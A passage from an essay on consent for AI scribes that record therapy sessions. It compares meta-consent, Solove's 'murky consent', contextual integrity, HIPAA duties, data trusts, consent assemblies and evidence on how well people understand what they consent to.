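*Meta consent* (2015), by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, proposes letting people decide in advance how researchers should ask for their consent, an approach called meta-consent. For each type of data and research, a person fills in a table with one of four answers: ask me about every project, ask me only when a project falls outside a broad area I have approved, always allow it, or never allow it. If a project falls into two categories, the stricter answer applies. So a person who always allows research on her health records but wants to be asked about commercial projects would get a request if a company wanted to use those records.

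Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested the idea with a smartphone app. They invited 1,000 Danish adults, and 221 completed it, taking a median of about 4.4 minutes. For public research, 45% chose to allow every use and 30% wanted to be asked each time. For private commercial research, 15% chose to allow every use and 62% wanted to be asked each time, though 4% refused outright. The participants were making choices about research in general, not therapy transcripts, and they were somewhat better educated than most Danes. Still, the gap suggests that a vendor should not treat a client's willingness to help science as permission for its own product research.

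Most users rated the choices easy to understand, but the app did not test their understanding. Only 32% opened any of the extra explanations. This points to a risk in O'Neill's layered approach. If a clinic mentions the vendor's copy only in a lower layer, most clients will not know about it.

Manson helped develop the waiver theory, but he thinks biobanks have no duty to offer meta-consent. *The biobank consent debate* describes someone who asks to borrow a camera for a long holiday and warns that he will be out of reach. The owner might have preferred that he call before using it in the rain. She can refuse to lend it, but he hasn't wronged her by offering only those terms, and he can ask somebody else. Likewise, a biobank can offer everyone the same honest terms and recruit those who accept. If participants could each design their own terms, the biobank would have to track thousands of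 settings and wait for busy people to reply.

The argument is convincing for biobanks, which rarely need any particular person. But a therapy client can't easily change therapists to avoid bad terms. If she can refuse the scribe and receive the same care, the clinic probably doesn't wrong her by leaving out a menu of settings. But if she must also accept the vendor's research to get her therapist's full attention, she is under pressure that the camera's owner never faced. Asking separately about notes and research would remove most of that pressure with far less effort than full meta-consent.

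Manson (2020) adds in *The case against meta-consent* that Ploug and Holm themselves believe broad consent tends to expire. People who chose it would then need to be asked again, which would make meta-consent much like dynamic consent and possibly more work. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports another objection, that nobody can foresee every way machine learning will use stored data. This objection applies mainly to "always allow", since a client who chose "ask me" would hear about a new use before it began.

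### More time and more prompts

The main objection to all these repairs is that they take time and add questions. One Toronto-area physician estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit. A physician in the New York study called a consent plus an explanation "a waste of time" when every second counts. More questions might also lead people to agree or refuse out of habit, which Ploug and Holm call routinisation.

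If the therapist spent two to five minutes on the explanation at the start of each of her 25 weekly sessions, it would take between 50 minutes and about two hours a week. The scribe saves her at least five and a half hours, but it saves them in her evenings, while the explanation would use up her clients' session time. This is a good reason to send the details in advance and give the full explanation only once.

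Defenders of dynamic consent and meta-consent reply that standing preferences can reduce the number of questions. Kaye and colleagues point out that a participant can still give broad consent and turn off updates. Browser settings that send the same privacy choice to every website work the same way. If 20 of the therapist's 25 weekly clients chose a standing yes and five asked to decide each time, she would have one longer conversation with each client and then ask 230 times a year instead of 1,150.

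Standing consent can become outdated, though. A client who agreed in January to the recording of conversations about work stress may want something different in June, when she starts to talk about an affair. Ploug and Holm propose reminding people regularly to review their choices. In therapy, the recording light and the pause control would have to serve much the same purpose between reminders.

### The checkbox rewritten

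In the repaired version, the therapist no longer ticks "I confirm the client has consented". Before the first session, the client receives a message such as this:

> Your therapist would like to use a note-taking tool. It records your sessions and sends the audio to the tool's maker, whose software drafts the notes. Normally only your therapist hears what you say, so this is your choice. If you say no, your therapist will write the notes herself, and your care will not change.

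The message would include the company's name, how long it keeps the audio and the transcript, and a link to more details. Below it, the client would see two questions with empty boxes.

| Question | Answers | If she ticks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| May the tool record your sessions to draft your notes? | Yes, until I change my mind; ask me each session; no | The scribe stays off |
| May the company also keep a copy, with names and contact details removed, to improve its product? It cannot delete this copy later. | Yes; no | The company keeps no copy |

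Ploug and Holm suggest that broad consent could be the default for people who never fill in their table. A therapy clinic should not copy this, because doing so would treat silence as permission to record.

At the first session, the therapist would ask the client to explain in her own words where the recording goes and what happens if she says no. After that, the therapist's screen would show the client's current choice. If a client wants to decide each time, the screen would offer "yes" and "no" buttons of equal size, so that the log could also record refusals. The client could press one herself on a tablet. If the vendor changed what it kept or why, the scribe would stay off for each client until the clinic had told her about the change and she had answered again.

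## The view that legal duties should replace reliance on consent

However well a clinic rewrites its checkbox, the client still has to judge a vendor she has never dealt with, and what happens to her words depends on what the vendor does after she ticks the box. People who hold the third view would place legal duties on the clinic and the vendor that apply whatever the client has agreed to. Few of them want to abolish consent, but they would make much less depend on it.

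Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, writes that American privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves" because it does so little to protect privacy. American law, however, relies on consent more and more even as doubts about it grow, according to Levinson and Pozen's *Disconsents* (2026). Tschider, in *The Consent Myth*, finds that organisations increasingly treat consent as the standard way to demonstrate a commitment to privacy.

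### Consent as a weak licence

*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes two ways of getting consent to the use of personal data. Under notice and choice, the usual American approach, a company posts a privacy notice and treats anyone who keeps using its service as having agreed. Under express consent, the European approach, people must actively agree, for example by ticking a box. Solove thinks the consent obtained either way is mostly fictional, because silence isn't evidence of agreement and people who tick a box can rarely weigh the risks, which depend on how the company later combines and analyses their data. In a book excerpt on TeachPrivacy, he admits that after 25 years of studying privacy he still can't make thoughtful choices about his own. To judge one company properly, he would have to question its engineers and read its data-transfer agreements, and thousands of companies hold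 his data.

Solove thinks that asking for consent more clearly, as reformers usually recommend, can make things worse. A company with only a privacy notice knows its legal position is weak and may handle data cautiously, whereas a company with documented express consent may feel entitled to do more. If he is right, the therapist's 1,150 logged ticks a year create a risk, because the vendor can cite them to justify new uses of the recordings. Solove states without qualification that opt-in consent emboldens companies, but he cites no evidence, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

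He would still keep consent, because without it the government would have to decide how everyone may share their data, and some people gladly trade theirs for discounts. He proposes "murky consent", a status between full consent and none. It would give a company a narrow licence that the person could revoke. A court or regulator could declare the consent invalid if the company breached any of four duties, so that the company could never be sure a tick was enough.

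The therapist's client is in a better position to consent than someone browsing websites, because a person she knows is asking her about one tool and can answer her questions. Solove accepts that clear consent is sometimes possible, and her consent to having notes drafted may be an example. The vendor's own use of her transcripts is much closer to the cases that worry him.

### Four duties in the therapist's office

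Solove's duty to obtain consent appropriately requires a method that suits the risk. A posted notice may be enough for low-risk data, but riskier uses need an opt-in, and the riskiest need warnings and delays to prevent snap decisions. Recorded psychotherapy is presumably near the top of that scale. The client's ticking the box would not excuse a clinic that handed her the consent form on a tablet as she hurried in late, or a receptionist who misled her about where the recording goes.

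The duty to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations would change more. Solove gives the example of a company that adds a line to its privacy notice so it can train AI on people's data. If people wouldn't reasonably expect that use, the line is not enough, whether the company relies on silence or on a click. A therapy client expects her words to be used for her care, so the vendor in the running example couldn't keep transcripts for product research just because she had ticked a box that mentioned it in passing. The vendor would need a legal basis other than consent or what Solove calls actual consent, which he expects to be hard to get. A client might give actual consent if she talked the research through with her therapist and then said yes to a separate question about it.

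However, clients' expectations can change to match common practice. If every scribe kept transcripts for ten years, a reasonable client might come to expect it, and the duty would protect her less. Solove ties reasonableness to an idealised version of common social norms, which helps only if someone can define that ideal.

Under the duty of loyalty, anyone who seeks a client's consent must put the client's interests first. This would rule out a retention setting that is on by default because it helps the vendor. Solove also applies the duty to terms that make people give up their right to sue, so a clinic couldn't include such a clause in its recording form. The scribe is a harder case because it partly benefits the therapist, who has less work to do in the evenings. Taken literally, the duty might forbid her to record a client who gains nothing from the recording. A more workable test would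 be whether the recording leaves the client worse off than handwritten notes would.

The duty to avoid unreasonable risk requires weighing a danger against what people get in return. Solove points out that someone can consent to be a firefighter but not to the risk of flammable products. If the vendor keeps the audio until the therapist has checked the draft, the client benefits because the therapist can correct mistakes. Keeping it for another five years gives her no benefit and leaves the audio open to theft, and her ticking the box wouldn't make that lawful. Since this duty also covers harm to society, a regulator might also consider the client's brother, whose drinking takes up half the session.

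### Elvy's reply

*Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024) is a response invited by the journal that published Solove's article. Elvy agrees with most of the article but finds the line between high and low risk unclear, and thinks consent should be meaningful at any level of risk. A fixed line would be awkward in a family doctor's office, where a routine visit can turn sensitive without warning.

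Elvy also thinks contract law has more to offer than Solove allows. In *Berkson v. Gogo* (2015), a federal court in New York had to decide whether customers of an internet company had accepted terms that included compulsory arbitration. The court put the burden of proof on the company and set out four questions, which Elvy adapts to privacy:

- Did the person know that by going ahead she would be subject to the company's data practices?
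- Could she easily find the terms?
- Did the design of the button or box hide how much they mattered?
- Did the company draw her attention to anything that would change what a reasonable person takes her privacy rights to be?

The box labelled "I confirm the client has consented" does badly on all four counts. The client may not know that a vendor exists, the retention terms are in the therapist's settings, the label uses the one word "consented" to cover everything, and nobody points out that the vendor has a copy. This approach also allows a person to agree to some terms and not others, so a client's consent might cover drafting notes but not product research. Solove's duties would give much the same result, but Elvy reaches it with a test that judges already use.

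However, the test only improves how companies ask for consent. Elvy agrees that consent alone can't protect people and that the law should sometimes stop companies from using consent to justify harmful practices. For example, California's consumer privacy act voids contract terms in which people waive their rights under the act.

### The same session sent to two places

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is one way to work out which expectations deserve protection. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. The norms of a setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship, determine which flows are appropriate. Patients accept that a doctor will share their details with a specialist, but they would be shocked if the doctor sold those details to a marketing company.

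A full description of an information flow includes its subject, sender, recipient, type of information and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes. Information may pass in confidence, for money, because the law requires it, or with the subject's consent. Consent is therefore one of many possible conditions, and the other four parameters matter too.

The table compares a session sent to a note-writing service with the same session sent to model training, for a hypothetical vendor that does both.

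| | Note-writing | Model training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The client and the people she mentions | The same |
| Sender | The therapist | The vendor's note-writing service |
| Recipient | The vendor's drafting software, then the therapist | The vendor's engineers and the model they train |
| Type of information | Everything said in the session | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, with deletion once the therapist signs | On the vendor's terms, with no return or deletion |
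| Use | The client's own record | A better product for other customers |

The last row, use, is an addition to the theory. Anupam Datta, who works with Nissenbaum, has urged her to make it a sixth parameter, and she is increasingly persuaded. Use matters here because the vendor already holds the recording when it starts training, so it could argue that nothing has flowed to anyone new. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that remember what users tell them, calls this kind of shift in use "contextual migration" and treats it as a privacy problem even if the company got the information legitimately.

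Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but lets a new practice override them if it better serves the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. Traditionally, only the therapist hears a session, so both columns need a defence.

There is a reasonable case for using AI to write therapy notes, since the client may get more of her therapist's attention and the vendor soon deletes the audio. But Nissenbaum warns that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away. If clients hold back because of the scribe, as Gerke and Simon's imagined patient did about drugs, the scribe undermines the therapy it is supposed to support.

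Model training is harder to defend, because the client bears the risk while the vendor and its other customers get most of the benefit. Nissenbaum accepts that the purposes of healthcare can override a patient's wishes, for instance when doctors share information with public health officials to contain a disease. A vendor's wish for a better product is a much weaker reason, even if later patients would get better notes, and especially if the vendor could train on sessions recorded with actors or paid volunteers. The client's tick changes only the transmission principle in the table.

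Nissenbaum's earlier essay, *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), helps explain why consent seems to work in medicine. It observes that surgical patients rarely grasp the details of what they sign, but sign because they trust the surgeon's training, the licensing boards and the oversight of other doctors. Websites have had no such system behind them, so their consent forms have to carry "the entire weight of expectation". An AI scribe combines the two situations. The client consents because she trusts her therapist, who has a licence to lose, but her consent also gives access to the session to a company that has no such licence.

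Nissenbaum also doubts that better notices can solve the problem. A complete notice is too long to read, and a short one leaves out details that matter. She calls this the transparency paradox. The short message proposed for the therapist's clients omits who runs the vendor's servers, how the vendor removes names and which staff can open a transcript. Adding those details would bring back the ten-page form. Nissenbaum would still give consent a robust role once rules for each setting support it.

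These ideas have influenced scholars more than legislators. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticizes the theory of contextual integrity, calls it perhaps the dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, but notes that American state privacy laws still rest largely on notice and choice.

### When a digital choice deserves weight

Richards and Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that digital consent is most valid when people are rarely asked for it, can easily picture the possible harm, and have reason to take the decision seriously. The further a request is from these conditions, the greater the risk that the consent is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated.

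A consent checkbox before every session does poorly by these standards. A weekly client sees it about 46 times a year, finds it hard to picture a leak from a distant server, and wants to get on with her session. A single conversation at intake does better. The therapist could ask, "How would you feel if a stranger read a transcript of today?" That would make the harm easy to imagine, and the client would have to answer only once.

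For everything else, Richards and Hartzog would rely on rules that make companies trustworthy. Their *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) examines a proposal to require companies to be loyal to the people who trust them with their data. Jack Balkin, another law professor, has proposed a similar idea called "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must act in another person's interest. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes Balkin's definition, under which a business becomes an information fiduciary when its relationship with someone gives it special duties about the information it obtains. Balkin had companies like Facebook and Google in mind.

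Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that the information fiduciary proposal would make people complacent about the power of such companies and give up on stronger regulation. They also see a conflict of loyalties. LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* quotes their argument that the proposal would solve few problems, and those only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, weakening fiduciary law, or both.

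This criticism is strongest against companies that make money by watching their users. A scribe vendor that charges therapists a monthly fee can protect clients without giving up its income. Therapists also owe their clients confidentiality, so extending that duty to their vendor is a smaller step than turning Facebook into a fiduciary. But the vendor still has a conflict of interest if investors value it for its transcripts. In that case, a flat ban on secondary use of transcripts would be easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty, because nobody would have to prove whose interests the directors put first.

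### Rules that apply whatever the client ticked

American health privacy law already works largely without consent. Under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a clinic may use and share patients' information for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking them. Those purposes include drafting notes, so HIPAA doesn't require the client to tick a box before the clinic sends a recording to a vendor, although state recording laws may still require her consent.

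HIPAA requires a vendor that handles identifiable patient information for a clinic, called a "business associate", to sign a contract limiting what it may do with the information. The vendor must protect the information, report breaches, and return or destroy the information when the contract ends, if that is feasible. Federal regulators can penalise the vendor directly. For some other uses, including most marketing and any sale of patient information, the clinic needs the patient's written authorisation. Solove cites this authorisation requirement as an American example of express consent.

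HIPAA also shows how much a system of duties can leave uncovered. It covers therapists who send insurance claims electronically, but may not cover those who take only private payments. It sets no deadline for a vendor to delete a recording while the contract is running. It also doesn't protect information once someone has properly removed the identifying details. If the contract allows, the vendor can remove them itself and keep the result for product research. The vendor in the running example could therefore keep its copies under HIPAA without any client's consent.

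Legislators could require vendors to delete audio and transcripts within seven days of the therapist signing the note, and forbid secondary use of therapy recordings even with names removed. SimplePractice's seven-day limit and Kaiser's 14-day limit are policies that the companies can change. A statutory limit would also protect people discussed in therapy who were never asked for consent, such as a client's brother.

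European law already has general rules of this kind. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the data they need for specified purposes, even when a person has consented. Klonick (2025), in *Ban Cookie Banners*, argues that enforcing these rules would greatly reduce online tracking without pop-ups. Klonick wants to abolish cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept small tracking files, because advertisers have moved on to other tracking methods and the banners let governments claim to have dealt with a problem that remains. Klonick suggests replacing them with browser settings that signal a person's choice to every site, limits on invasive advertising, fiduciary duties and products that protect privacy by default. In September 2025 the European Commission opened a review of its cookie rules, partly to reduce consent fatigue, the decline in attention said to occur as consent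 requests multiply.

Klonick's argument is about cookie banners, and only part of it applies to therapy. Like a cookie banner, a clinic's checkbox can give the impression that somebody has dealt with privacy, so little might be lost by dropping the therapist's 1,150 attestations. But no longer asking the client would take away her option to refuse the scribe. If she says no, her therapist writes the notes by hand and no company hears the session.

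Some laws remove the client's choice. Illinois, for example, forbids companies to offer therapy by AI alone, even to clients who want it. A ban on recording therapy would be just as easy to check, but it would also stop clients and therapists from using an AI scribe that they find useful and whose vendor deletes everything promptly.

### What a model may later produce

A different argument for legal duties concerns generative AI, which produces new text, sound or images from patterns in its training data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can consent to a company training a model on their data but cannot meaningfully consent to everything the model might then produce.

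The "scope problem" is that nobody can foresee a model's outputs. A voice actor may let a company use recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could imitate the actor's voice endorsing a politician. A model trained on therapy transcripts might reproduce a client's story closely enough for a friend to recognise it.

The "temporality problem" is that people cannot properly withdraw their consent. Once a model has learned from someone's data, removing its influence may require retraining the model. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" methods, one of which splits the training data into parts so that developers can remove data more selectively. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that these methods are hard to run at scale and can't recall material that has already spread.

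They call the last difficulty the "autonomy trap," in which people who consent now may help build systems that restrict them later. Their example is a lending model that learns from financial histories and then limits who can borrow. A therapy client might similarly help train a model that an employer later uses to screen job applicants for signs of depression.

These objections have little force against using AI to draft notes, because the output is one document that the therapist reads and corrects. Kaiser and SimplePractice also say they don't train models on this material. Even if a vendor does train on transcripts, the scope problem may not be decisive. Millum and Bromwich's volunteer validly agreed to take a drug that had a risk nobody had discovered, and a client could likewise accept that nobody knows what a model will produce. But the volunteer can stop taking the drug, whereas the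 client can't easily remove her sessions from a trained model. Pistilli and Trevelin think AI developers very likely fail to honour the GDPR's right to withdraw consent. The temporality problem is therefore the best of their three reasons for legally restricting training on therapy sessions.

### The charge of paternalism

Suppose a client wants to give the vendor her transcripts because its software keeps mishearing her accent. A critic of legal duties will ask why a regulator should stop her. Solove answers with examples from other fields. American regulators keep a drug off the market if its benefits don't outweigh its known risks, but patients can still choose among approved drugs. Cars must meet minimum safety standards, but people can still buy motorcycles. He would forbid only unreasonable risks, which leaves people free to make bad bargains, such as buying lottery tickets.

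The duties also bind companies, not clients. The client can still tell anyone she likes about her sessions, and under Solove's scheme she could give the vendor her transcripts through actual consent. A flat ban on secondary use would stop her from doing so, so it needs a stronger justification, such as the difficulty of withdrawing data from a trained model. Retention limits can be paternalistic too. A client with a poor memory might want to replay her sessions for a year, and a strict seven-day rule would prevent it. Lawmakers could exempt copies that a clinic keeps for the client at her request.

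In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent". They would recognise consent only when a person actually understood and agreed, and would require whoever designs the request to produce reliable evidence of this. They therefore reject tolerating murky consent. Solove would doubt that their standard could work for thousands of websites, but a therapist has about 25 clients and only one scribe to explain. She could use teach-back and note each client's answer. In therapy, the law could therefore require both this evidence before recording and strict duties afterwards.

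A more practical weakness of Solove's plan is that it is deliberately vague. He wants regulators to decide case by case what is reasonable, so that organisations stay cautious. Unlike a large vendor, a therapist who works alone cannot pay lawyers to estimate the risk. Fixed limits on retention and reuse would be less flexible, but she could comply by choosing a vendor that meets them and checking her settings.

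Duties also depend on enforcement. The client can't inspect the vendor's servers, so she may never learn that the vendor kept a recording it should have deleted. If she refuses the scribe and her therapist leaves it off, the vendor has no recording to keep. This is a good reason to preserve her right to refuse, even under the strictest rules.

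## The view that groups or independent bodies should decide

If a client refuses, the vendor's terms stay the same for everyone else. If she agrees, the vendor also receives details about other people, such as her brother. People who hold the fourth view would therefore let a group of the people affected, or an independent body, make some of these decisions.

### Why one person's answer may not be enough

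Some information is about several people at once. One sibling's genetic test reveals something about the others, and a client's therapy session can reveal a good deal about her family. A therapist cannot get consent from everyone a client mentions, and the client probably would not want her therapist to contact her family to ask. A group that included people whom clients mention could at least decide what the vendor may do with such details.

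Individuals also have little bargaining power. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, point out that companies hold data from many people, which lets them invest time and expertise that no single person can match. The New York study by Lawrence and colleagues cites a Kaiser evaluation in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused the scribe when clinics gave standard notice. In a clinic with 500 clients, that would be at most two people, too few for any vendor to rewrite a contract. If all 500 acted together, the vendor could lose the clinic's business. They could also spend a day questioning a security engineer, while a client deciding alone has a few minutes before her session.

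### Consent assemblies

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", which would decide for a whole population whether companies may use data for a given purpose. The idea is based on citizens' assemblies, randomly chosen groups that study a policy question and make recommendations, as Irish assemblies did on abortion and same-sex marriage.

A regulator or company would start with a written request describing the planned use, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority, would then choose the members. Organisers of existing assemblies invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then select 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the population in age, gender, income and similar traits. Kyi and colleagues would also balance members' attitudes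 to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, such as children.

Members would hear from companies, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, then discuss the request with a facilitator and negotiate terms. They would make one decision for each purpose, because holding an assembly for every company would take too long. They could accept the request, reject it or attach conditions, such as a limit on how long companies keep the data. Only recommendations with at least 75% support would go forward, and a new assembly would reconsider the question when the technology or the law changed.

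An assembly's decision would set a default for everyone, and anyone who disagreed could opt out. Kyi and colleagues admit this fits awkwardly with the GDPR, which requires specific consent from each person. They suggest that assemblies could instead recommend settings for each person to accept or change, or that legislators could make an assembly's decision a legal basis in its own right. Under a default, a clinic could record a therapy client because she had said nothing, whereas a recommended setting would still require her to answer.

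Kyi and colleagues have not tested any of this. They worked through two invented cases and asked an outside expert on citizens' assemblies to check them for realism. In one, an assembly refuses to let websites sell users' old photographs to a company that trains an image generator. Kyi and colleagues wrote that outcome themselves, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence of what real members would decide. They also cite research on existing assemblies, in which three quarters of the proposals had more than 90% agreement. This suggests that people who study a question together can usually agree, but not that the terms they agree on are good.

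*Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* (Kapadi, Turner-Uaandja and colleagues, 2025) describes a citizens' jury in Manchester that decided a similar question. A research team wanted to use anonymised hospital records to study a change in radiotherapy, and UK law did not require it to ask patients. The jury of 24 patients, carers and members of the public met for two days in 2022, heard eight talks and spent about 160 minutes in small-group discussion. The jurors decided that the team should go beyond the law by telling patients about the study and letting them opt out, without requiring each patient to tick a consent box.

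### Trustees who hold members' data rights

Unlike an assembly, which breaks up once it has decided, a data trust would go on representing its members. In a trust, a trustee holds rights and must use them for the benefit of others. Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people pool their legal rights to see their data, move it to another provider and have it erased. Trustees would use those rights to bargain with companies, sending members' data to those that accept the trust's terms and withdrawing it from those that don't.

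The trustees would be independent of the companies that collect the data, because they would owe their members undivided loyalty. If a member sued, the trustees would have to prove they had acted properly. One trust might favour medical research and another might keep risks as low as possible, and members could switch between them. Delacroix and Lawrence think this would especially help patients, who now often have to decide about research while waiting for a serious diagnosis. Similarly, a client could choose a trust long before she needed a therapist.

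As Delacroix and Lawrence read the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints for her, but cannot yet hand over her rights of access, transfer and erasure to trustees. Even if she could, the vendor in the running example couldn't find its copies of her transcripts to erase them, so the trustees would have to stop it from making copies.

Data trusts don't settle what to do about information that concerns several people, either. For genetic data, Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a family trust, in which one person entrusts her genome for the benefit of her relatives. This seems unlikely to work for therapy, since a client may be in therapy because of problems with her relatives.

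### Bodies that can set consent aside

Some independent bodies can already let researchers proceed without consent. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research, can waive consent if a study meets five conditions in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

England and Wales have a separate procedure for confidential patient information, under section 251 of the *National Health Service Act 2006*. According to the Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, the section exists because some important research and health service work needs identifiable records, and asking every patient isn't practical. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a committee of volunteers, advises on each application. The Health Research Authority decides research applications, and the health secretary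 decides applications for other uses.

| | US research waiver | Section 251 support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research | Medical purposes, including research and running health services, that improve care or serve the public interest |
| Necessity | The study isn't practicable without the waiver or, if it uses identifiable data, without the identifying details | No other reasonably practicable way to achieve the purpose, given the cost and available technology |
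| Protection | Minimal risk at most, and no harm to participants' rights and welfare | Compliance with data protection law and, for research, approval by an ethics committee |
| Telling people | Afterwards, where appropriate | The Group expects notice and a chance to opt out |
| Limits | No waiver for people who refused when asked for broad consent to storage and reuse of their data | Not mainly for deciding the care of particular individuals |

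Neither procedure would let the therapist skip asking her client for consent, because she can ask in person and the note is mainly for the client's own care. A vendor that wanted identifiable transcripts from health service clinics to study its software's mistakes might have more reason to apply under section 251, but it would have to explain why it couldn't ask the clients or use anonymised transcripts.

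Applicants must also consult the public. The Health Research Authority's *Public involvement for CAG applicants*, updated in March 2026, tells them to ask people similar to the patients concerned whether using the information without consent is acceptable, and to report both positive and negative answers. It warns that rural or deprived communities may have different views. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *Sub Committee Minutes May 2023* (2023) describes a case in which the applicants had asked a parents' advisory group about collecting patients' health service numbers, birth dates, sex and postcodes.

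The decisions are fairly open to challenge. Under the procedure in the Health Research Authority's *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002*, the authority publishes the Group's minutes and records any decision that departs from the Group's advice, so outsiders can read why it allowed a use. They can also request a review within 14 days.

### A patient panel for the scribe

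Suppose the invented therapist works in a clinic with 20 therapists and 500 clients. The clinic asks a local patients' charity to run a panel over two paid days. The panel has 15 members, about as many as the smallest citizens' assemblies. Twelve are clients chosen by lottery from volunteers. The other three are local people who aren't clients, included because clients talk about relatives, neighbours and colleagues. The panel hears from the vendor, an independent security engineer, a therapist who likes the scribe and a client who refused it.

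The panel considers each use separately and approves it only if 12 of the 15 members agree. It might allow the scribe to draft notes if the vendor deletes the audio and transcript within seven days and each room has a pause button, but reject the vendor's product research. The clinic could carry out the rejection the same afternoon by switching off retention for every client, which no client can do for herself. It would have to negotiate the seven-day limit, but the vendor would have good reason to agree because the clinic's therapists could make 23,000 recordings a year.

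Each client would still decide whether the scribe records her at all, in which sessions, and when to pause it. Kathiramalai and colleagues found that some patients opposed this kind of AI whatever the circumstances, so no terms the panel negotiated would satisfy everyone. The panel would already have limited what the clinic may ask for and ruled out the terms most likely to harm the client, so she would have less to work out before ticking the box. Once a year, the panel could check how many clients had refused and whether the vendor had kept to the terms.

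### People who disagree

With a 75% threshold, an assembly can overrule up to a quarter of its members, along with everyone outside it who shares their view. Kyi and colleagues accept that their scheme reduces individual autonomy, and they rely on the opt-out to limit this loss. But people can opt out only if they know an assembly has made a decision.

Patients in England can opt out of the use of their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care, but the opt-out doesn't always hold. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's *CAG Annual Report 2022 23* describes how some national audits of health care won exemptions from it. The people who opt out are not a random sample, so leaving out their records could hide a danger to patients, which is a serious reason to overrule someone. The clinic's panel would avoid most of the problem of overruling opt-outs because it could only overrule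 clients who wanted to share more than it allowed, which is a much smaller imposition than recording someone against her will.

It is also doubtful that a group's decision is consent. Faden and Beauchamp hold that to consent is to authorise something. On that definition, a client who joins a data trust has authorised its trustees, but a client whose neighbours were chosen by lottery for an assembly has authorised nobody. Kyi and colleagues compare assemblies to elected governments and trade unions, but voters choose their representatives, while a lottery chooses an assembly's members. The best reply is to stop calling the decision consent. An assembly can make fair rules, as a legislature does, without anyone pretending that each person agreed to them. Applicants under the section 251 procedure already ask to use information "without consent".

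### Who gets a seat, and who sets the question

Random invitations don't guarantee a representative panel, because people can decline them. The organisers in Manchester recruited through existing networks and made a particular effort in deprived and minority ethnic communities. Of the 24 jurors, 17 were women and 17 were aged 50 or over. The ages suit a study of lung cancer, but the gender balance is harder to defend. Recruitment would be even more difficult for a therapy clinic. A client who is hiding an addiction from her employer has a lot to lose from a leak, so she may also not want to sit on a panel of therapy clients. The organiser could let her take part online under another name or send written comments.

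Another worry, raised by Delacroix and Lawrence, is that only people who already think about their data would join a data trust. For everyone else, they suggest publicly funded default trusts that are easy to leave, similar to default pension funds. But a default trust would represent people who never chose it, which raises the problem of authorisation again.

A panel can also serve the interests of whoever set it up. A clinic that has already paid for a scribe might ask its panel which terms to attach, but not whether to use the scribe at all. Kyi and colleagues want a neutral organiser, and cite research suggesting that powerful interests can't easily sway assemblies by how they frame an issue. In Manchester, the research team helped design the programme and gave some of the talks, though an outside academic and a member of a minority ethnic advisory group checked the material for balance.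 The jurors still asked for more than the law required, which is mildly reassuring, but an opt-out probably hindered the team much less than a refusal would have.

The lack of evidence is harder to answer. The consent assembly and the data trust are proposals, and the Manchester article reports what one jury decided but not whether the decision helped patients. The Confidentiality Advisory Group has a long public record, but its minutes mainly show which applications succeeded and why. A clinic could start to gather evidence by comparing the vendor's terms before and after its panel met. It could also give other clients the same information the panel had and ask whether they would accept what the panel accepted. If most said no, the panel would have failed to represent them.

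## Do people understand what they agree to?

The four views disagree about how much a client must understand before her consent counts. Most of the evidence on how much people actually understand comes from clinical trials, where researchers have quizzed participants about their consent since at least 1980. On average, roughly a quarter to a half of participants misunderstand any given part of what they signed.

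### What trial participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that asked trial participants, or the parents of children in trials, about at least one part of the consent they had given. The studies covered 135 groups of people. Tam and colleagues left out simulations and experiments designed to improve understanding, so their figures describe ordinary practice. They combined the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true share of people who understood to differ between groups.

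The table gives some of their results. Its last column adds the nearest equivalent for a client whose therapist uses an AI scribe.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent for a therapy client |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% | She can have the scribe turned off |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% | Software is recording her |
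| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% | She can refuse the scribe |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% | A transcript could leak |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% | Who receives the recording |
| What other treatment they could have if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% | Her therapist can write the notes by hand |
| Chance decides which treatment they get (randomisation) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% | None |

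Only 54.9% could name even one risk.

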